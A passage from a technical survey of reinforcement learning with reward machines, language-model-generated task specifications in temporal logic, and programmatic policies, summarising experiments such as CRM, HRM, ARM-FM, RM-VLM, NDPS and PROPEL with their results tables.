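In the office, the agents practised four tasks in turn, and the researchers ran each method 60 times. CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. HRM learned faster at first but settled on slightly worse policies, as expected given its short-sighted options. When the agents had only one task, bringing both coffee and mail, CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller, because it could no longer reuse one task's experience for another. In the crafting game from the policy sketch experiments, where rewards are rarer, the baseline had almost no chance of succeeding.

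The water world is a box of coloured balls that move and bounce. The agent is one of the balls and has to touch others in a given order, such as red, green and blue with no other colour in between. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents used deep Q-networks. CRM again ended up with the best policies, while HRM learned faster at first. Shaping made every method worse when one network had to learn all ten tasks.

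In the last environment, HalfCheetah, the agent controls a simulated running robot by setting the force on six joints. In one task, the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps and HRM about 6. The HRM robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot it by a few steps before it could turn around, while the CRM robot learned to brake in advance. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

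The researchers designed the other HalfCheetah task to favour HRM. The robot has to run past four intermediate points to a distant point F, and the machine gives the reward of 1,000 only at F. Counterfactual experience adds little because nothing the robot comes across on the way to F would have earned a reward in a different machine state. In the lap task, by contrast, a robot looking for one end of the track may happen to reach the other, which would have. HRM gives a bonus at every intermediate point, and hurrying to the next point is nearly the best policy. It reached F in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took about 120 in some runs.

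Both methods usually need more computation for each step, because they make an update for every machine state or every edge. The average running times for some of the experiments were:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting game, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
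| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

With many tasks, the difference is large because the agent makes counterfactual updates for every state of every task's machine. In a fast simulator, the extra computing time offsets some of the gain in sample efficiency. The updates are more worthwhile on a physical robot, or when the baseline would never find a reward.

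### Where the events come from

The labelling function was perfect in all these experiments. That is easy to arrange in a simulator, which stores the position of every coffee machine. A robot with a camera needs a detector for each event, as it would with a hand-written hierarchy.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) do without a separate labelling function. The condition on each edge of their machines is a formula over the agent's raw observations, such as "the robot's horizontal position exceeds 5". Their agents did as well as agents with ordinary reward machines and better than standard reinforcement learning agents. The approach should suit observations that are meaningful numbers better than raw pixels.

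### Learning the machine from experience

If the designer supplies only the events, the agent can try to learn the machine. Most methods begin with a trivial machine and record a trace of each episode, which is the sequence of events that occurred. When a trace contradicts the machine, for instance because the agent completed the task but the machine didn't reach a successful ending, a search program looks for a new machine that fits all the traces so far. Researchers have used logic solvers and program synthesis, among other methods, for this search.

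Like learned options, a learned reward machine can't help the agent achieve its first success, because the learning program needs successful traces to infer the task's requirements.

The learned machine may also leave out a step that matters, because many methods look for the smallest machine that fits the traces. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office that the robot can enter only after it has been to the coffee machine. Every successful trace includes both events, but reaching the office is enough to explain every success, so the smallest machine omits the coffee step. It recognizes success correctly but no longer divides the task into two parts, which was the reason for having it.

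### When the detectors make mistakes

A wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Suppose the coffee detector is 99% accurate. It fires on 99% of visits to a coffee machine and stays silent on 99% of visits to other squares. Parac and colleagues calculate how far the robot should trust it when 2 of the 108 squares have coffee:

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

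More than a third of the alarms are false because coffee is rare, so the detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm than a correct one.

Their agent therefore keeps a probability for each machine state. After the detector fires once, the agent assigns about 0.65 to having coffee and 0.35 to not having it. The policy network takes these probabilities as input along with the observation. To learn a machine, the agent draws ten possible versions of each noisy trace and looks for a simple machine that fits most of them, since some contain detector errors.

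The researchers tested detectors whose alarms were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, at first with noise only on the first event in each task. The agents learned their own machines and did about as well on most office and water-world tasks as agents given correct hand-written ones, but took longer because they had to find the machine first. A method that learned machines without allowing for noise got much worse when the detectors made mistakes. An agent with a recurrent network, which has to develop its own memory, never solved the office tasks reliably. It solved two of the three water-world tasks, mostly more slowly, and made no progress on the third.

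When every detector was noisy on the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the correct one. False alarms from the office detector gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was finished, and the program ended an episode once this probability reached one half. The probability happened to rise more slowly with the learned machine.

The method has clear limits. With detectors that were 80% accurate, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, but did somewhat worse with four and much worse with five, because each extra step lowers the chance of recording a successful trace without errors. The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether it has completed the task. Finally, it treats repeated readings as independent evidence, so a robot that stands still while the detector keeps firing raises its estimated probability of having coffee from 0.65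 to 0.96 in two more steps, although it has learned nothing new.

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, tested an earlier version that stored its Q-values in a table. The experiments didn't finish within 24 hours when all the detectors were noisy and only half of their detections were correct.

### Machines that are too strict

A reward machine can be too restrictive even when its detectors work perfectly. In a version of the crafting game, the agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. If the designer thinks only of the iron bridge, the machine gives no reward for a rope bridge, even when there is grass nearby and the iron is on the other side of the map. A formula such as "eventually have a bridge" allows either bridge because it leaves out the steps, but it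 doesn't help the agent find them.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, use a planner to build the reward machine. The designer describes each high-level action by what it requires and what it changes. For instance, using a factory requires wood and iron, uses them up and produces a bridge. The planner finds every plan that reaches the goal, including plans that leave the order of some steps open, and combines them into one machine. At each point the agent can continue with any plan that fits what it has done so far.

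They proved that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because this machine allows everything the stricter one allows. If the designer's description includes every event that the fastest solution depends on, the agent can learn the fastest solution overall.

They tested this on three crafting tasks, with ten maps of 41 by 41 squares for each and 10 million training steps per agent. The permissive machine led to higher rewards on all three tasks. In one, the agent could finish by collecting either gold, which requires a bridge, or a gem, which requires an axe. The results on one map, from a starting position where the gem was the better choice, were:

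| Machine | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Permissive, all plans | 60 |
| Gem only | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge only | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge only | never finished |

The agent with the permissive machine found the right plan for its position, but it took longer to train, especially on the task with gold and gems, because it had more machine states to explore and more routes to compare. A designer who is sure which plan is best can avoid the extra training time by writing only that plan into the machine.

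The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions, but these descriptions are usually short enough that this doesn't matter. The permissive machine still depends on what the designer wrote down. If the description doesn't mention grass, the planner never finds the plan for a rope bridge, and the machine is as strict as a hand-written one.

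## Reward machines written by language models

A reward machine has two parts that someone normally writes by hand: the automaton and the labelling function that detects its events. Varricchione and colleagues used a planner to generate the automaton, but a person still had to describe every high-level action. Since 2025, several systems have used language models to write one or both parts from a task description in ordinary English, and the automaton has turned out to be easier to write than the labelling function.

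### Event detectors in Python

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models, a generator and a critic. The generator writes a reward machine in a fixed text format from a description of the environment and the task. The critic checks the machine against a checklist covering missing cases, unreachable states, setbacks without a penalty and rewards that an agent could exploit. It then either approves the machine or lists changes for the generator to make in another attempt. A person can take over from the critic in any round.

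In a grid task called DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The models produced this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ (has the key) | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ (door open) | at the goal | end | 1 |

The agent receives these rewards on top of the environment's own reward for reaching the goal.

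The generator then writes a Python function for each event, and a critic reviews the code. The function for "has the key" looks up the variable where the simulator stores what the agent is carrying. The door function checks every grid square for an open door. The prompt has to list the variables the functions may use, so this approach depends on access to the environment's code.

The generator also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A program converts the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The policy network takes this embedding as input along with the observation. One network carries out every subtask, so what it learns about blue keys can help it with red ones. In Andreas and colleagues' policy sketches, by contrast, each subtask name was an arbitrary symbol with its own network.

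### What the generated machines added

GPT-4o wrote the machines for the single-task experiments. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

In DoorKey, a deep Q-network with the generated reward machine earned more reward than the alternatives at every grid size, even when the layout changed each episode. It also earned nearly the maximum reward on three harder grid tasks that needed longer plans. In one of these, the key to the second door was in a room behind the first door. A plain deep Q-network, a deep Q-network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself made no progress on the three harder tasks.

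In Craftium, a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, the agent had to mine a diamond, which first required wood, stone and iron. The environment rewarded only the diamond. With the generated reward machine, the agent consistently completed the whole sequence, while the same learner without it made almost no progress. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the machine raised success rates on most of the five tasks tested, compared with a reward for success alone.

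The learners without a machine also had no subgoals and no event detectors. Like Parr and Russell's maze experiment, these experiments therefore measure how much the added knowledge helps. They don't show whether a person would have written a better machine.

An ablation experiment removed the rewards, the embeddings, or both to see what each contributed. One agent practised up to ten grid tasks at once. With neither part, it failed as the number of tasks grew. The embeddings alone helped a little at first. The rewards alone let it learn several tasks, but it struggled because it couldn't tell which subgoal was active. With both, its success rate stayed high on all ten tasks.

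Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained an agent on two tasks, then gave it a reward machine for a third that combined subgoals like those it had practised. The agent solved the third task without further training. They tested only one new combination, in the same environment, so the result provides little evidence of how often such transfer works.

The researchers had open language models of different sizes write reward machines, detectors and instructions for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models produced correct output much more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than at writing correct detector code. Another language model judged correctness, and the researchers did not train agents on all 1,000 machines to confirm its verdicts.

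### Event detectors that look at images

A robot with only a camera has no variable that stores what it is carrying. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Python functions with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. A language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes a shared list of events. For each task, it writes a small reward machine for every independent subtask, and a program combines them. The vision-language model answers a question about each event, such as whether the drawer is open, for recorded images. Querying it at every step would take too much computation, so a small network learns to reproduce its answers.

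Some of the answers are wrong, so the agent keeps a probability for each machine state, as in the earlier work on noisy detectors. After the detectors report a set of events L, the new probability of machine state u′ is proportional to

Σ (old probability of u) × P(the machine moves from u to u′ and the detectors report L)

where the sum is over all machine states u. The second factor depends on how often each detector errs and on which events can be true together. The second of these is new, and it lets the agent recognize some reports as implausible.

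For example, suppose the task is to reach a red object on a grid of 64 squares. Six squares hold a triangle or a circle in red, green or blue. There is one detector for each colour and shape. Each fires 90% of the time when it should and 5% of the time when it shouldn't. The agent has not yet reached anything red, and the detectors report "red" but no shape. The possible explanations are:

| The agent is on | Prior probability | Probability of this report | Product |
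|---|---|---|---|
| an empty square | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.0407 | 0.0369 |
| a green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² = 0.0005 | 0.00003 |
| a red object | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.0772 | 0.0024 |

The probability that the agent has reached a red object is 0.0024 / (0.0369 + 0.00003 + 0.0024) ≈ 0.06. An agent that treated the report as certain would consider the task finished. If the detectors report both "red" and "circle", the same calculation gives 0.84, because two simultaneous false alarms are unlikely.

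The agent's reward is the change in its expected total reward so far. If reaching a red object is worth 1 point, the agent receives 0.06 points for the first report and would have received 0.84 for the second.

The method still needs some correct labels, because the researchers estimate each detector's error rates by comparing its output with those labels on a set of recordings.

### How well the images worked

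Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the language model's part separately, with ten attempts at each of 12 tasks. The generated machine accepted the same event sequences as an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six machines were malformed. When the researchers supplied the right list of events, all 120 matched. When the model had to write each machine in one piece rather than subtask by subtask, only 87 of 120 matched, and it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps could come in several orders.

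However, experts wrote the machines and event lists used to train the policies. The researchers therefore tested each step separately, and no agent learned from a generated machine and image-based labels together.

The experiments used three environments: the grid of coloured shapes; a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube; and a room of boxes and balls seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agents learned from recorded experience, with five training runs per task. The table gives the fraction of episodes in which they succeeded, except for the loop task. For that task, it compares the number of laps they completed with the number completed by an agent with true labels.

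| Task | Best method without a machine | Labels taken at face value | Probabilities over machine states | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: the same, in a loop | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid: three colours, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
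| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close and lock both (Close+Lock) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: cube into drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: cube into drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Room: three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Room: all six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Room: three balls, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
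| Room: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The methods without a reward machine either imitated the recordings or asked the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task. These methods had trouble partly because an image of the grid doesn't show which objects the agent has already visited. In a separate test on "reach a triangle, then a circle", the model's progress estimates correlated at 0.54 with the true order of the images. When the researchers coloured visited objects yellow, the correlation rose to 0.88.

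The labels in the grid and room tasks were so accurate that tracking probabilities didn't help the agent. It helped a lot on the robot tasks, though some of the gain came from extra machine states. For instance, the machine required the drawer to be unlocked before it could be open, so a false report of an open drawer couldn't move the machine forward too early.

Close+Lock is the only task that requires recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window. The vision-language model was right about whether the window was fully open only 59% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would have been right about 64% of the time. Bad labels don't explain the whole gap, because a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on Close+Lock with the same labels, though it did worse than the first on both cube tasks.

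Even rare labelling errors matter in long tasks. Parac, Ardon and colleagues took the grid task with six ordered objects and flipped each true label with a probability of 2%. An agent that believed every label lost track of the correct machine state in 46% of episodes. It succeeded 55% of the time, while one that used probabilities instead succeeded 79% of the time. When the flip probability was 5%, their success rates were 16% and 52%. But when the second agent assumed an error rate of 10% instead of the true 5%, it never succeeded, because its probabilities became too spread out to learn from.

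The researchers also compared their approach with *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), whose detectors learn from correctly labeled recordings. On the grid, agents with labels from the vision-language model did as well as those using *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*.

### From English to temporal logic

Camacho and colleagues showed that formulas in linear temporal logic can be converted to reward machines automatically, so a program that translates English into such formulas can also produce reward machines. Other systems generate the machine directly. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) mention two of these in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, both by Alsadat and co-workers, that give a language model a few examples and some knowledge of the domain. Potteiger and colleagues used language models with behaviour trees, a kind of hierarchical controller, to shape rewards.

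A policy can also take a formula directly as input. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) describes a robot model that receives temporal logic instead of a natural-language instruction. In a test with five consecutive tasks, it completed 3.80 on average, compared with 3.49 for a baseline that received natural language.

Translating natural language into temporal logic, like writing a reward machine, requires getting the logic right and connecting its terms to the world. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured the two tasks separately. One test instruction is for a warehouse robot to "drop off the long chair to the loading dock", which the translator has to match to the event `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. When placeholders replaced such phrases, the best translator got every formula right in all three test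 environments, but its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60% when it also had to identify the events. The test used small language models from 2025 or earlier.

Language models also translate English into temporal logic less accurately as the formulas become more complex. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a test in which models had to recover 897 distinct, randomly generated formulas from English descriptions. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 68% of the formulas and GPT-5.5 recovered 63%. Random formulas can be stranger than anything a designer would ask for, so these figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary tasks.

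### Who checks the specification

A generated specification can be perfectly well formed and still describe the wrong task. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The models were right on the first attempt between 63% and 83% of the time. One short requirement defeated most of them. It permits manual override except when either of two conditions holds, and a typical translation was

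ALWAYS [(automatic mode AND NOT condition 1 AND NOT condition 2) IMPLIES NEXT (override permitted)]

This implication requires the system to permit override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid override when either one does. In that case, the part before IMPLIES is false, so the implication is true whether or not the system permits override. Only two of the six models got this requirement right even once in five attempts.

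The critic in ARM-FM is supposed to catch such omissions, but people still had to intervene. On one grid task, the generated machine did not cover the case where the agent drops the key. On another, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On Meta-World, the agent learned to grasp the object without moving it to the target, so a person rescaled the rewards.

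The reward machine that the paper prints for Meta-World still contains a loophole. The agent earns 0.2 for coming near the object and 0.4 for grasping it. If it lets go, it loses 0.4 and the machine returns to its starting state, where being near the object earns another 0.2. Each cycle of grasping and letting go therefore gains the agent 0.2, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent gained reward by riding in circles. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy provided no cycle earns a positive total, and they state that every machine in their experiments meets this condition, but this one does not. A short program could have found the loophole by adding up the rewards around each cycle, and a penalty of 0.6 for letting go would have closed it.

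In the printed machine for Craftium, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are attached to transitions that don't exist, so the machine as printed rewards only wood. The agent learned the whole sequence anyway, so the training program probably used the rewards in some other way. The paper lists this machine among those that needed no human correction.

Some checks can be done without knowing what the designer wanted. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests whether a formula can be satisfied and whether it is trivial, and makes small repairs to formulas that are nearly right. The override formula would pass both tests, so someone still has to compare it with what the designer intended.

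Bayat and colleagues leave that comparison to the user. Fixed rules translate the formula back into English, and the program builds a controller only after the user confirms the result. Because the rules follow the formula exactly, any error in the formula also appears in the back-translation, whereas a language model's own explanation might omit it. The back-translation of a long formula can be hard to read, though. To save the user's time, *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) asks for help only when the translation is uncertain. It offers a statistical guarantee on the success rate, but the guarantee may not hold for tasks unlike those used for calibration.

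*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) checks formulas using concrete examples, which are easier to judge than the formulas themselves. It has language models write four candidate formulas and converts each one to an automaton. A program then finds traces that some candidates accept and others reject. Language models judge whether each trace fits the original text, and the candidates are revised until they settle. If all four candidates make the same mistake from the start, comparing them won't reveal it.

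Saha and colleagues tried this on 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words each. The process settled on a formula for 107 of them, one of which was trivial. For each of the other 106, people looked at one of the shortest traces that broke the formula and decided whether it also broke the law. In 89 cases it did. This test can expose a formula that forbids something the law allows, but it can miss one that is too permissive. The override formula would probably pass, because refusing override in normal conditions does break the requirement. To find its mistake, a reviewer would have to see a trace the formula accepts even though the system permits override under one of the two conditions that rule it out.

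## Policies written as programs

A reward machine defines the task, while the policy is still a table or a neural network. A programmatic policy is itself a program, written in a restricted language. The designer supplies the language's grammar, and a search procedure looks for a program in it that earns a high reward. Unlike with Parr and Russell's machines, where a person writes the program and learning fills the gaps, the designer writes none of the program, but the grammar still limits the agent to behavior that some program in the language can describe. In exchange, the designer hopes for a policy that people can read and check, and that keeps working in situations that did not occur in training.

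### A grammar for a racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. At every step, the driver receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and the steering. Engineers often handle such jobs with PID controllers, which push one reading toward a target. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller adds up terms for the current error, the sum of recent errors and the change since the last step. The researchers expected that a good driver would switch between several PID controllers, but they didn't know what numbers to put in them or when to switch. Their grammar leaves exactly those things open:

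```
controller:  c1 × (target − reading)
             + c2 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + c3 × (previous reading − reading)

test:        a weighted sum of sensor readings is above zero,
             or several such tests joined by AND / OR

program:     a controller,
             or IF test THEN program ELSE program
```

The paper calls this grammar a sketch, though it has little in common with Andreas and colleagues' lists of subtask names. For Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, the search found an acceleration program equivalent to this one:

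```
IF the car is within 0.001 of the centre line
THEN target = 0.44
ELSE target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
               + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
               + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

If the car is away from the centre line and its engine speed has been steady at 0.35, the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20. If the engine speed then rises to 0.353, the last term becomes 48.79 × (−0.003) ≈ −0.15, and the acceleration drops to 0.04. The program therefore reduces the acceleration as soon as the engine speed starts to rise, well before it reaches the target.

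Reading the program also shows that the condition on its first branch can hardly ever be true, although it looks like a sensible rule about driving faster in the middle of the road. The position sensor runs from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other, so on a track ten metres wide, the branch applies only when the car is within half a centimetre of the centre line.

### Searching for the program

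A small change to a program can turn a fast lap into a crash, so the reward gives the search little guidance about which change to try next. Verma and colleagues got around this by training a neural network first and then looking for a program that imitates it. They called the method neurally directed program search, or NDPS:

1. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network to drive the track.
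2. The network drives one lap, and the search records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
3. The search lists short program templates that the grammar allows, tunes their constants to match the recorded actions, and tries the closest imitators in the simulator. The one with the highest reward becomes the current program.
4. The current program drives a lap. The search looks up what the network would have done in each situation along the way and adds these examples to the records.
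5. The search makes variants of the program by deleting parts and regrowing them from the grammar. It tunes the constants of each variant and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's over all the records.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 is included because an imperfect program gets into situations that the network avoids, such as heading for a wall, and recordings of the network's own laps don't show what to do in them. Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which were necessary. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, and "failed" means that twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

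| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program found by NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| The same, with no conditionals in the grammar | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| The same, with no network to imitate | 2:07.09 | failed |
| The same, without step 4 | failed | failed |
| The same, with a general policy language instead of the driving grammar | failed | failed |

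The search made no progress in the general language, so the designer's knowledge of PID control was essential. The conditionals added very little, as expected if the learned condition is almost never true.

### Other ways to search

Imitation works badly if the network drives in a way that no program in the language can reproduce. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by no longer keeping the network fixed. Their method, PROPEL, starts from a program π and trains a network f to correct it, so that the car follows

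h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s)

where λ is a small number that keeps the correction modest. The search then finds a new program that imitates h, and the cycle repeats. Because the teacher always stays close to the current program, the language is more likely to contain a good imitation. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the errors from imperfect imitation don't build up from one round to the next.

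PROPEL began with a simple hand-written PID controller that never crashed but took 313 seconds to drive the 3.2-kilometre G-Track. Over 25 training runs, its final programs had a median lap time of 94 seconds there, compared with 108 for NDPS and 79 for the network. On the hardest track, Alpine-2, 92% of the networks crashed and so did their NDPS imitations, while only 16% of PROPEL's programs did. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead of the hand-written controller, it failed on several tracks. Much of its reliability therefore came from the controller, which the designer supplied in addition to the grammar.

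LEAPS, introduced in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), learns programs without needing a neural network to imitate. The programs control Karel, a robot that can move and turn on a grid and pick up or put down markers. They are written in a language with loops, conditionals, and tests such as whether the square in front is clear.

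LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into a program. The training encourages programs that behave alike to have similar numbers, even when their text differs. To solve a task, LEAPS samples many points in this space of numbers, decodes and runs the programs, and concentrates the next samples around the best ones. A small step in the space usually changes behaviour only slightly, whereas a small edit to a program's text can change it a lot. LEAPS uses the same space for every task. On a stair-climbing task, this search earned the full reward of 1, while picking the best of 64 random points earned 0.18. However, LEAPS has trouble finding programs more complex than its random examples.

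Programmatic state machines, which Inala and colleagues introduced in 2020, suit behaviour that repeats. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a car that has to leave a tight parking space. In one mode, the car moves forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front. It then switches to a second mode, in which it reverses to the right, and alternates between the two until it has room to pull out. To find such a machine, a teacher program looks for sequences of actions that earn a high reward without straying too far from what the current machine would do. A student then groups similar stretches of these sequences into modes and searches for simple conditions for switching between them.

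In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) proved that even a small language can contain the best policy for one class of gridworlds. The agent crosses a map divided into regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. A rule that fixes one direction per region can fail, because the shortest path sometimes crosses a region twice in different directions. Their language therefore consists of instructions of the form "from this edge, head for that one, or for this other one if you can't reach it", which the agent repeats until it reaches a subgoal. They proved that the shortest path always has such a program, and put an upper limit on the program's length. A path that spirals inward needs instructions for only four edges, however many turns it makes. The result assumes a known map and no randomness.

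### Do programs generalize better?

The strongest practical claim for programmatic policies has been that they cope better with new situations. Verma and colleagues trained a network and a program on the track CG-Speedway-1, where the network was seven seconds a lap faster. But on four new tracks of similar difficulty, the network crashed every time, while the program finished all four. The program also steered much more smoothly. When the researchers blanked out the engine-speed and position readings half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

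PROPEL's results showed the same pattern. In 20 pairs of tracks, each with one track for training and a different one for testing, most of its programs finished the test track in ten pairs, while most networks did so in two. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in eight of the pairs most of the networks crashed even on the training track.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs generalized because they drove slowly, whatever form their policies took. The reward at each step was

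β V cos θ − V |sin θ| − V |d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line, with β = 1. Every term grows with V, so going faster increases the reward whenever β cos θ is larger than |sin θ| + |d|. If the car points straight ahead and d is 1 at the edge, that holds anywhere on the track. With β = 0.5, it holds only in the middle half. The researchers trained new networks with β = 0.5 and got these lap times:

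| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 | all 4 |
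| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 | all 4 |

Most networks that learned their training track could now drive the unseen tracks too. However, fewer than half of the networks learned their training track, so the cautious reward did not make them reliable. The networks trained on Aalborg drove faster than the program and still generalized, so speed isn't the whole explanation. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also stop generalizing if a better search made them faster, but didn't test this.

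For Karel, Trivedi and colleagues had compared LEAPS with a network that received the whole grid and with a recurrent network that received only what the program could test. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a simpler network the same local input plus its own last action. That action is enough to tell going upstairs from going downstairs, which can look identical from a single square. Each table cell gives the average reward on the small training grid and then on a 100 by 100 grid.

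| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, local view | Simple network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
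| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the program on every task. In Harvester, where Karel has to collect a marker from every square, neither kind of policy worked on the large grid. The whole-grid column is weak evidence about generalization because that network's input changes size with the grid. Trivedi and colleagues had to train it again on the large grids, so the zeros mean that it failed to learn there.

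The designer of a language for Karel chooses both the form of the policy and the facts it can test. On four of these five tasks, the choice of facts was apparently enough, provided the network was simple. For example, an agent given only local facts can learn to follow the right-hand wall of a maze, which works in a maze of any size.

The parking task gave a mixed result. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, and the tests used gaps of 11 to 12:

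| | State machines | Deep Q-networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions solved, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Starting positions solved, test gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Trained policies that solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Narrowing the gaps hurt the networks far more than the state machines, but only because the networks had done so much better before. Six of the 15 networks solved all 100 positions with the training gaps, and none did with the narrower ones. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 in each case.

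Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should test programs on problems that need something hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue, rather than conclude that programs are no better than networks. In their example, SparseMaze, the corridors are two squares wide, so the agent can't simply follow a wall and has to keep track of where it has been. A language model evolved a Python program that uses breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores squares in order of distance using a queue. The program solved every maze tested, on grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11 on the two sizes.

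This comparison has the same flaw that the researchers found in earlier ones. The prompt for the language model explained how to read the map of the walls and the position of the goal, and the program used both. The network received only a local view. SparseMaze may well be a good benchmark, but a fair test on it would give both kinds of policy the same information.

### Can people read the programs?

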